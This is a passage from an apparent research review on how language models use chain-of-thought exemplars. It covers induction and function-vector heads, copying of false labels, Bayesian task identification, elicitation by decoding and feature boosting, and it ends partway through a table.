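Researchers have found parts of the network that copy. The best known is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define as an attention head that continues a repeated sequence in the way it went before. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next token, with help from another head in an earlier layer:

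1. At each position, the earlier head adds information about the preceding token. The list of numbers at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the end of the text, the current token is "cat". The induction head compares it with the records at earlier positions and finds a match at "sat".
3. The head gives that position a high weight, brings over the information that the token there is "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

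Once "sat" is in the text, the same procedure makes "on" more likely, and so on through the sentence. The induction head can do this even if these words never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where repetition is the only pattern that could help predict the next token.

An induction head could easily reproduce a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", but it would have more trouble with the parts of the template that change from problem to problem. After the model writes "The answer is" at the end of the stamp problem, an exact induction head would promote the wrong number, 39, because 39 followed that phrase in the Leah exemplar.

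Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also have heads that do this more loosely, matching an earlier passage that is only similar to the current one and making something similar to what followed it more likely. They argue such heads might account for most of what models learn from a prompt. Their evidence is causal for small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced this learning, but mostly correlational for large ones. They measured the learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which differs from solving a new problem after a few exemplars.

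### Copying relations and meanings

Later work found heads that copy less literally. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, examined InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. When an ordinary induction head attends to a word, it promotes that word. Some heads instead promoted a related word from earlier in the text. Such a head might respond to "pen" by promoting "nice", which described the pen, or "writing", which is what a pen is for. They found between 5 and 15 such heads for each of seven relations, including part and whole.

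They also followed the model through its early training on small classification tasks, such as labelling a fruit followed by a month as 0 and a month followed by a fruit as 1. The model began to give answers in the right format after about 1.6 billion tokens, but learned the rule behind the labels only after about 4 billion. The semantic heads appeared mainly around then. At least in this model, a correctly formatted answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has grasped the pattern in the exemplars.

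Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested a similar distinction by separately disabling attention heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. With the token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate a list of words. Disabling the meaning-copying heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left literal copying intact. When they disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a short program in a different style without changing what the program did.

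The template account is more plausible if copying can work by relation or meaning, since a model could then reuse a number's role without reusing the number itself. But this also makes the account harder to test. If reproducing any relation found in the exemplars counts as copying, then so does applying their rule to new content.

### Function-vector heads

Function vectors are an alternative to induction heads as the main explanation of how models use exemplars. A function vector is a list of numbers that compactly represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers extract it from certain attention heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task. The average loses the particular countries and keeps what the prompts have in common. When researchers add the vector to a network's activations, the network can often perform the task without useful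 exemplars in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and calculated

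score = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).

A high-scoring head carries enough information about the task to compensate for the shuffled exemplars. Induction heads were identified using repeated random tokens, much as in Olsson and colleagues' work.

The highest-scoring induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven of the 12 models. But function-vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores, and vice versa, so an experiment that removed induction heads might also remove some of the network's information about the task. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2 percent of one kind in place whenever they removed the other.

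To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average across their whole collection of tasks, which erased any information specific to the prompt. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten exemplars in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads made models much less accurate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model both mattered about equally.

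If exemplars worked mainly through literal copying, removing the copying heads should have ruined performance, so these results count strongly against a pure copying account of such tasks. The larger models needed a representation of the task, and later sections consider whether it results from inferring which task is meant. However, the tasks had short answers and no rationales, and literal copying may matter more in a chain of thought, where many phrases recur. The removal may also have missed looser kinds of copying, because a test on random tokens tends to miss the meaning-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues describe.

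Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, challenge this idea by reducing how much a model is trained to copy. They excluded a token from the training signal whenever it could be predicted from an earlier repetition in the text, which removed 31.7 percent of tokens. The resulting one-billion-parameter model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences.

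The model that copied less did about as well as the ordinary model on 34 tasks that call for answers not given in the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after the pairs "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". Its average accuracy was 19.5 percent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still appear in an exemplar by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the model that copied less did better, with 22.1 percent against 15.1. Part of the ordinary model's score had evidently come from copying answers in the prompt. Both models are small and their accuracy is low, but a model can clearly learn to use exemplars without first becoming good at literal copying.

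### How false labels get copied

Copying can still determine an answer, especially when the exemplars all make the same mistake. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 exemplars of text classification with false labels. The labels were consistently wrong, so every vegetable, for instance, might be labelled "sport". As the number of exemplars grew, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J increasingly chose the false label used for that class in the exemplars. A merely confused model would have spread its errors over all the wrong labels, so GPT-J was following the false pattern.

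Halawi and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into a prediction, as if the network had ended there, to see where false exemplars began to reduce accuracy. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false exemplars. It then diverged sharply, at about the same layer on most datasets. With false exemplars, GPT-J's average accuracy was 37.4 percent, and it rose to 47.7 percent when they switched off everything after layer 16. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers had nearly the same effect (47.6 percent), while switching off only the feed-forward parts had almost none (38.0 percent).

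The late layers contain what Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads. For the input "beet", such a head attends to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and promotes that label. It matches inputs by class, so it copies less strictly than the head in the cat example. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between true and false exemplars by an average of 38.9 percent across 14 datasets. Accuracy with true exemplars fell only slightly, and removing five random heads had little effect.

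This is causal evidence that a network can copy false content from exemplars, and that it does so after earlier layers have produced a somewhat better prediction. However, more than half of the difference remained, so other parts of the network must contribute. A similar mechanism may explain why Ye and colleagues' false sums misled text-davinci-002, since those errors were also of one consistent kind. But Halawi and colleagues studied single labels with many exemplars, not rationales, and such heads could interfere at many more points in a chain of thought.

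### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

Exemplars can mislead a model even when they contain no errors. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of the sentences in sentiment-classification exemplars and changed the labels to match. A sentence that calls a film wonderful, labelled positive, might become "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. The models then classified unedited sentences.

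| Model | 32 original exemplars | 32 edited exemplars | 32 neutral statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama-2-7B scored 96.4 percent with no exemplars but ended up little better than chance. The neutral statements, such as "The sun rises in the east", served as a control. They did much less harm than the edited sentences, so the problem was not simply a lack of useful examples.

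Accuracy fell less when Qiu and colleagues used edited sentences that looked less like the originals, at least while the edited exemplars were a small share of the prompt. Loose copying would produce this pattern. A model that copies the label of the most similar-looking exemplar may match a sentence praising a film to one that contains the same praise after "I can't say", and so label it wrongly. Qiu and colleagues prefer a broader explanation, in which the edited exemplars make reversal look like part of the rule. Their results do not rule out either explanation.

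In one test on logic problems, researchers added distracting facts to the exemplar questions and shuffled the premises, but left the rationales and answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8 to 51.9 percent, but Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1 to 86.6 percent. Sensitivity to surface form seems to be largely a weakness of small models, though the reasoning models in *From Harm to Help* also showed some.

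### What copying leaves unexplained

Copying explains why chains of thought resemble the exemplars in layout, stock phrases and order, and why they drift off the subject when the exemplars do. It can also explain wrong answers after exemplars that are consistently wrong. What it can't explain is how text-davinci-002 wrote valid chains after invalid exemplars. We can see this by using the invalid Leah exemplar as a template for the problem about Omar's stamps:

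27 − 18 = 9; 9 + 20 = 29; 29 − 6 = 23.

The right answer is 25. A model that filled in this template would get it wrong, and would write irrelevant steps on the way.

A defender of the copying account can propose a looser template that only requires the model to restate the facts, write some equations and give the answer. That template fits the results, but it doesn't determine which numbers to combine or whether to add or subtract them, so the model must get this from somewhere other than the exemplars. In answering the question about the pets, PaLM wrote that dogs have four legs and birds have two. The question gave only the number of animals, so the leg counts must also have come from somewhere other than the exemplars.

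It is also unclear why text-davinci-002 copied irrelevance from its exemplars but not invalidity. Perhaps it can copy only surface features, or perhaps it copied irrelevance because the irrelevant exemplars were all faulty in the same way, while each invalid one had its own mistake. To separate these explanations, researchers could use exemplars that stay on the subject and all make the same logical mistake, such as comparing two amounts where the question asks for their total. If the model then made that mistake in its own chains, consistency would be the better explanation, and models would be able to copy bad logic as well as form.

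## Exemplars as evidence about which task is meant

The task-identification account tries to explain how a model chooses the right operations for a new problem, which a template alone doesn't explain. On this account, the model learned many kinds of task in training, and the exemplars help it identify the one the user has in mind. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*. Their prompt gave GPT-3.5 the answer 2 for the US and 66 for France, then asked about Japan. The model failed, since many rules could link countries to numbers. When the exemplars also explained that the US has area code 1, so the answer is 2, the model wrote that Japan's code is 81 and correctly answered 162. It must already have learned the code and how to double a number, so the rationales mainly helped it identify the task.

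A question may not specify the task even when its subject is obvious. The question about Leah's chocolates doesn't show whether the user wants a number, a worked solution or a hint for a child. One exemplar with a rationale makes it much more likely that the user wants a worked solution, and further exemplars narrow down details such as the layout.

### Updating the odds

The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* credits Xie and colleagues with the first account of this process as Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising beliefs using evidence. In their idealised training data, every document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which governs how the text continues. The model predicts by averaging over all the concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt.

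Suppose there are two candidate tasks, A and B, and n exemplars, e₁ to eₙ. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | e₁…eₙ) / P(B | e₁…eₙ) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(e₁ | A) / P(e₁ | B)] × … × [P(eₙ | A) / P(eₙ | B)].

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the exemplars. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how common the two tasks were in training and what the question and instructions suggest. Each remaining term is a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that exemplar if the task is A divided by its probability if the task is B. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the exemplars are independent once the task is fixed.

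Real prompts complicate the inference because they differ from training documents. A biography typically moves from a name to a nationality and then an occupation, but a list of exemplars jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that inference still arrives at the right concept as exemplars accumulate, as long as the evidence in each exemplar outweighs the error from these unnatural jumps. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks' accuracy on new prompts rose with the number and length of the exemplars, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial to this ability.

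Hu and colleagues extended the theory to exemplars with intermediate steps, or rationales. The task influences every step as well as the answer, so a rationale can supply evidence about the task that the answer alone does not. In their simplest case, with n exemplars, the error due to uncertainty about the task shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn), where λ measures how different the right task's exemplars are from those of its closest rival. Their bound on the error is larger for tasks that were rare in training. They also proved that, for an ideal model, rationales can't increase the error on average across tasks, although they can increase it for a particular task.

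In one demonstration, GPT-4 had to evaluate expressions such as "London − Lagos", where each city stands for its longitude, so the answer is 0 − 3 = −3. The prompts contained ten exemplars, and the test had 200 questions.

| Rationale in the exemplars | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| London's longitude | 70.5% |
| Full working | 81.5% |
| Facts about London's population | 2.5% |
| Population facts, then London's longitude | 66% |
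| Population facts, then both longitudes | 80% |

The population facts were true and the exemplars still ended in the right answer, so an ideal Bayesian reader would have inferred from the answers that the task concerned longitude. The rationale evidently misled GPT-4, however. Adding both longitudes restored nearly all of its accuracy, but this doesn't show that identifying the task was enough, because writing out the longitudes also gives the model the numbers it needs for the subtraction.

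### Why a few invalid exemplars might do little harm

The formula can explain why models tolerate invalid rationales. Let A be "reason correctly" and B be "reason incorrectly". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds are 1,000,000 to 1 in favour of A, because most worked solutions in the training data are sound, and that each invalid exemplar favours B by a factor of 5. After n invalid exemplars, the odds in favour of A are 1,000,000 / 5ⁿ.

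| Invalid exemplars | Odds of correct over incorrect reasoning | Probability of correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 8 | 2.56 to 1 | 72% |
| 9 | 1 to 1.95 | 34% |
| 12 | 1 to 244 | 0.4% |

A model that followed this rule would write sound steps after three invalid exemplars, much as text-davinci-002 did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Each exemplar would still change the odds by the same factor, but the model's behaviour would barely change until the odds were close to even.

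The account therefore predicts that enough invalid exemplars will make the model fail. A stronger prior delays the failure only slightly. With prior odds of a billion to one, the reversal would come after 13 exemplars instead of nine. The strength of each exemplar matters more. If each favoured incorrect reasoning by a factor of only 2, reversing the original odds would take 20 exemplars.

### Tests with many faulty exemplars

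Yang and colleagues found this pattern, and the faulty exemplars did serious harm only when there were many of them. To get enough, they had GPT-4 generate 40 exemplars for each task and then falsified the rationales or the answers.

The coin-flip task, where false answers led the models to reverse their own, fits the account particularly well. Each false answer is what the reversed task would produce, so evidence for that task accumulates quickly. Random wrong answers to arithmetic problems don't support any definite rule. A task such as "give some wrong number" spreads its probability over many numbers, so each wrong answer is weaker evidence for it. The same would apply to the varied mistakes in Wang and colleagues' eight rationales.

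The gradual decline on arithmetic is harder to explain. With the invented numbers above, the probability of correct reasoning falls from 99.7 percent after five exemplars to 0.4 percent after 12. A model that always wrote its most probable continuation would switch abruptly. Models might switch at different points on different problems, which would smooth out the average, or the faulty exemplars might have confused them. Yang and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model assigned to each token it wrote, and found larger fluctuations after false rationales or answers. A model would be less confident whether it was divided between two tasks or confused by the exemplars. A stricter test would estimate the likelihood ratio from small numbers of exemplars and use it to predict when the model switches.

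In another experiment, they gave models GSM8K problems after exemplars from unrelated tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. The models still did arithmetic. With some of these prompts, they were nearly as accurate as with arithmetic exemplars, and much more accurate than with the instruction "Let's think step by step". The models apparently identified the subject from the question, and the exemplars influenced how they worked through it.

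### Exemplars that distinguish between tasks

If exemplars are evidence, their number should matter less than how well they distinguish the plausible tasks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (March 2026) illustrate this in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules equally well, since each city is both the capital and the largest city. The likelihood ratio between the two rules is therefore 1, and a hundred more pairs of that kind would not help. For the USA, however, the capital rule gives Washington and the largest-city rule gives New York. The pairs "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals.

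A test of this idea used two Qwen3 models, which had to name the sport associated with a country or the person associated with a company. Each task had ten ambiguous pairs, which fitted several rules, and ten identifying pairs, which fitted only one. The test questions were the same in both conditions.

| Task and model | 2 ambiguous | 2 identifying | 8 ambiguous | 8 identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
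| Sport, 235 billion parameters | 26.5% | 42.1% | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| Sport, 30 billion | 12.2% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| Person, 235 billion | 71.3% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 84.5% |
| Person, 30 billion | 73.5% | 90.8% | 82.0% | 99.0% |

In every case, the models did better with identifying exemplars than with the same number of ambiguous ones. But the larger model got worse at naming people when given more identifying exemplars, which the theory doesn't predict. The two sets of exemplars may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely they resembled the test questions.

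In October, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reported a more controlled test. The possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17, where the answer is the remainder after division by 17. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three operations, so an exemplar that uses them can't show which task is meant. An identifying exemplar uses inputs that give a different answer under each operation. Addition was always the right task, but one answer in twenty was wrong at random. On average, an identifying exemplar multiplied the odds of addition over either other operation by about 224.

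Tong and colleagues trained five small transformers to infer the operation, then varied the share of identifying exemplars in the prompt.

| Identifying share | Error with 1 exemplar | Error with 8 | Error with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.0% | 45.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 49.9% | 6.3% | 0.3% |

This is good evidence that transformers can accumulate evidence about a task roughly as the account describes. However, the networks used that evidence far less efficiently than an ideal reader would. After a single identifying exemplar, an exact Bayesian calculation leaves only 4.1 percent of the probability on the wrong operations. The networks were also trained on this kind of inference, so their results show what the architecture can do, but not how a language model uses the exemplar about Leah's chocolates.

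Both 2026 papers also examine conflicts between exemplars and familiar notation. In one experiment, the larger Qwen3 model saw exemplars that used × for addition, with correct sums as answers. As the number of exemplars grew towards 50, the probabilities it gave to the correct digits of a new sum stabilised. When the wrong symbol varied between ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating. The explanation is that a symbol repeated throughout the prompt counts as one piece of misleading evidence, whereas each new wrong symbol adds another. Consistency was harmless here because the answers were still correct sums, whereas the answers in the coin task were consistently false.

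The March paper presented wrong symbols that vary as an exception to its theorem that instructions matter less as exemplars accumulate. But its proof gave only an upper limit on the error, which doesn't show that the model must fail. The October paper makes the more careful claim that the model can still identify the task if the evidence from the exemplars grows faster than the misleading evidence from the symbols.

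### Recognising a task and learning one

Choosing between familiar tasks is different from learning a new one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two using 16 classification datasets. They define task recognition as identifying a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the exemplars, without using how they are paired. For example, film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. They define task learning as acquiring a new rule from the input-label pairs.

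They tested recognition by assigning the labels at random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". To test learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers. The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight exemplars, but neither larger models nor more exemplars improved the score much. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of exemplars, while large models improved steadily as exemplars were added. With 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with the ordinary labels. Learning was weaker on harder problems, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

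This may explain why invalid rationales can work, since they leave the subject and format intact, and that may be enough for a model to recognize the task. It also suggests that large models should be better at picking up a faulty method from many exemplars, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest models were the least affected by invalid reasoning. Training to follow instructions may be the reason. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such training strengthens a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) reports a similar tendency on subjective tasks, where larger models' predictions reflected their prior patterns of reasoning despite the rationales in the prompt.

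Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked how the abilities to recognize a familiar task from exemplars and to learn a new one from them developed during training. They found that the two abilities competed, and that the stronger the competition, the worse the model was at using exemplars. A model's response to faulty exemplars may therefore depend on how its training balanced the two abilities, as well as on its size.

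The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is not absolute. A large model might handle arbitrary labels by matching them to a familiar pattern, such as "sort these into two groups and use the given codes". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, could serve either process.

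### Wrong rationales with a label

An invalid rationale can be evidence for something else if the prompt labels it invalid. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one marked "Wrong Explanation". They tried several ways of corrupting the explanations, based on Wang and colleagues' categories.

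| Second rationale, marked as wrong | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain-of-thought prompting) | 69.2% | 40.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 76.0% | 45.6% |
| Numbers or names in the wrong order | 79.6% | 53.6% |
| Wording in the wrong order | 78.8% | 52.8% |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 79.8% | 48.8% |
| Irrelevant wording | 80.2% | 49.6% |

They then automated the method by shuffling the numbers and names in each correct rationale, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2 to 79.0 percent.

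The Bayesian account easily explains why the wrong rationales did no harm. A teacher who wants correct solutions might show a mistake and label it, so a labelled mistake is little evidence for "reason incorrectly". It is less clear why accuracy rose. Chia and colleagues suggest that the model learns which mistakes to avoid. If so, invalid reasoning should have been among the most useful kinds, because it most resembles a mistake that a model might make, but it helped least on both tests. A rationale about Patricia's hair helped more, though the model was unlikely to mention her hair when asked about chocolates. The contrast between right and wrong rationales may draw attention to what a good one looks like, or the extra text may help in some other way.

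### How literally to take the account

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the factor of 5. A literal Bayesian would consider how often someone trying to reason correctly would write the invalid Leah rationale. If one in a million such solvers would write something like it, compared with one in five solvers who reason incorrectly, each exemplar would favour incorrect reasoning by a factor of 200,000, and two exemplars would overturn prior odds of a million to one. For the factor to be as low as 5, solvers trying to reason correctly would have to produce such rationales a fifth as often as those who reason incorrectly, which would require training data full of flawed solutions to ordinary problems.

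Text from the internet contains many mistakes, and even published exemplars for BIG-Bench Hard had errors in them. But Wang and colleagues' rationales are unusual because most of them reach the right answer by irrelevant steps. The account may still hold because the answers are right. Someone who reasons incorrectly would seldom arrive at 39, so the answer is evidence of correct reasoning even though the steps are evidence against it. This fits with the much greater harm done by Ye and colleagues' exemplars, which had false sums and wrong answers. However, false rationales with right answers still halved accuracy in Yang and colleagues' test with forty exemplars, which counts against this explanation.

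Alternatively, the model may update only on rough features of the exemplars, such as their subject and layout, without assessing their logic. The likelihood ratios would then be close to 1 even without flawed training data. But this makes the account hard to distinguish from the looser version of prompt copying, in which models also respond to form and miss invalid logic.

Pan and colleagues' random labels pose a similar problem. With two classes and 32 exemplars, about 16 labels are wrong. Suppose that a person who is trying to label correctly makes a mistake one time in twenty (again an invented figure). Each right label then multiplies the odds of "label correctly" over "label at random" by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each wrong label multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. After 16 of each, the evidence favours random labelling by about 350 billion to one. A literal Bayesian reader would start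 to guess, yet the models' accuracy remained fairly stable.

A more direct test of Bayesian inference is the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a Bayesian learner predicts heads with a probability of 70 percent, generates the next coin flip from that prediction, and updates on the result, its new prediction must still average 70 percent, because the generated flip adds no information. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate this property. This counts against exact Bayesian inference, but not against the weaker claim that exemplars shift a model's expectations about the task.

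The formula also bears on Wang and colleagues' concern that models rely too heavily on prior knowledge. A model with very high prior odds behaves like one that ignores its exemplars until it is given many of them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested did respond to the evidence. The concern applies more strongly to Flan-PaLM, which hardly responded to any of the altered exemplars. Wang and colleagues call for tests that measure how much a model already knows about a task, because otherwise we can't tell whether it has learned anything from the exemplars.

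The theorems don't settle these questions, because they describe an idealised learner. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the task belongs to the family it saw in training. Hu and colleagues allow for imperfect training, but their bound still requires that training covered the task. Coverage matters because a Bayesian learner that gives a task zero prior probability can never identify it, however many exemplars it sees.

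The model might still perform such a task by combining steps it knows. To test this, Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, adapted Hu and colleagues' framework. They trained a modified GPT-2 on short chains of numerical operations and withheld some combinations. The network's error on the withheld combinations fell as training included more of the other combinations. When the operations used values outside the training set, exemplars of the new task did not ensure accurate answers.

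## Exemplars as a trigger for an ability learned in training

The content of exemplars may hardly matter under the elicitation account, because even an invalid rationale gets the model to start writing steps. This differs from the Bayesian account, in which the content must matter because exemplars serve as evidence.

If exemplars only trigger an ability learned in training, other triggers should work about as well, and exemplars should not help a model that already writes out its steps. If exemplars instead teach the method, they should still help such a model, at least with problems it often gets wrong.

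### Models that gain nothing from exemplars

Cheng and colleagues tested the second prediction on GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems from high-school competitions. Their models included the Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the experiment measures what exemplars add when another trigger is already present.

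Exemplars initially appeared to help on GSM8K because of a fault in the scoring. Widely used evaluation software took the last number in a response as the model's answer. Without exemplars, models often followed the instruction to put the answer in a box, and the software could pick up a different number. For example, it would score a response that boxed 39 and then mentioned "2 sisters" as answering 2. With exemplars, models tended to end with a phrase such as "So the answer is 39", from which the software could extract the answer. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the boxed number instead, the prompt without exemplars did best.

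They then tested whether any exemplars still helped, using the corrected scoring throughout. They tried several published methods of selecting exemplars, varied the number of exemplars, and used solutions written by stronger models. Better selection occasionally improved results on GSM8K by around 0.2 percentage points, but on MATH nearly every selection method did worse than no exemplars. Solutions from stronger models worked better than ordinary ones but rarely beat the prompt without exemplars.

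In most tests, damaging the exemplars also made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy, whether "XXX" replaced half the words, "XXX" replaced every word, or all the words were in random order. By contrast, text-davinci-002 had lost nearly half its accuracy when Wang and colleagues shuffled the wording of its rationales.

Cheng and colleagues' error counts cast doubt on their conclusion that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B got 91 problems wrong both with and without exemplars, another 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. A model that completely ignored the exemplars would have made the same mistakes each time. The exemplars evidently changed what the model wrote, though its accuracy stayed almost the same.

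Exemplars did raise the accuracy of some weaker models, namely LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the exemplars supplied intermediate steps that these models struggled to generate. Alternatively, the models may have had the ability but needed a stronger trigger than the instruction.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that small models gained nothing from rationales while the largest gained a great deal, which lends some support to the second explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that exemplars help most when a model can solve problems in steps but does not yet do so by default. Elicitation would produce this pattern, but teaching could too if a model needs some ability before it can learn from a prompt.

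### When exemplars do harm

Elicitation predicts that exemplars will not help a model that already reasons in steps, but it does not predict that they will hurt it. *From Harm to Help* tested reasoning models on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using exemplars closely matched to each question, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. A single exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes copied steps that did not fit the new problem, so we also need the copying account to explain these results.

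Exemplars may also stop a model from working step by step. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models did notably worse at mathematical and scientific reasoning with three answer-only exemplars than with none. The proposed explanation is that the exemplars led the models to give short answers instead of writing out their reasoning, as they otherwise would have. If so, standard prompting is a misleading baseline for current models, because it may suppress an ability that they would use without exemplars.

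### Changing only how the program picks tokens

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found a trigger that adds nothing to the prompt. They took the ten most probable first tokens and let the model continue from each by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This gave ten different responses to the same question.

In one of their questions, Kylar buys 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60 percent of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately gave the wrong answer, $60. When decoding started instead from "We", one of the less probable first tokens, the model wrote "We can calculate the price", worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $64.

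To choose among the ten responses, Wang and Zhou measured how confident the model was in each final answer. For an answer of n tokens, this is

confidence = (1/n) × Σ [P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)],

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The confidence was 0.994 for Kylar's $64 and only 0.029 for the greedy answer. In the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident response contained a chain of thought 88 percent of the time.

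Choosing the most confident response raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 percent. Sampling ten responses in the ordinary way and taking the most common answer gave only 40.6 percent, so having ten attempts does not explain the gain. Instructing the model to think step by step gave higher accuracy, at 75.1 percent. For the smaller Mistral-7B, however, choosing the most confident response worked better than the instruction (25.1 against 17.5 percent).

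The gains were much less even on artificial tasks.

| Task for PaLM-2 Large | Greedy decoding | Most confident of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, two possible flips | 70.0% | 94.0% |
| Coin, four possible flips | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Arithmetic, simplest version | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| Arithmetic, hardest version | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Sports understanding | 58.8% | 58.0% |

The model could usually produce a correct chain when the solution took one or two steps, but began to struggle at three. It lost track of the coin's state, and it calculated from left to right when the order of operations required otherwise. Wang and Zhou conclude that exemplars mostly bring out existing abilities on familiar tasks, but play a "teaching" role on artificial ones. For example, exemplars can show the model that it should write down the current state after every step.

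Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that false facts in the exemplars did the most damage on sports understanding. The decoding method did not help at all on the same task. Both results make sense if the model gets its method for this task from the exemplars. However, the two studies used different versions of PaLM, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Boosting a feature inside the network

He and colleagues raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by boosting one feature at the first generated token, and they did the same with five other models. To choose the features, they gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to think step by step. They ranked each feature by how much its average value at the first generated token differed between the two instructions. They then boosted the top-ranked features one at a time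 and kept those that consistently helped on training questions.

On new questions, they boosted a single feature for the two LLaMA models, five for the Qwen3 models, and ten for the Gemma models.

| Model (accuracy on GSM8K) | Direct answer | Direct answer with boost | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
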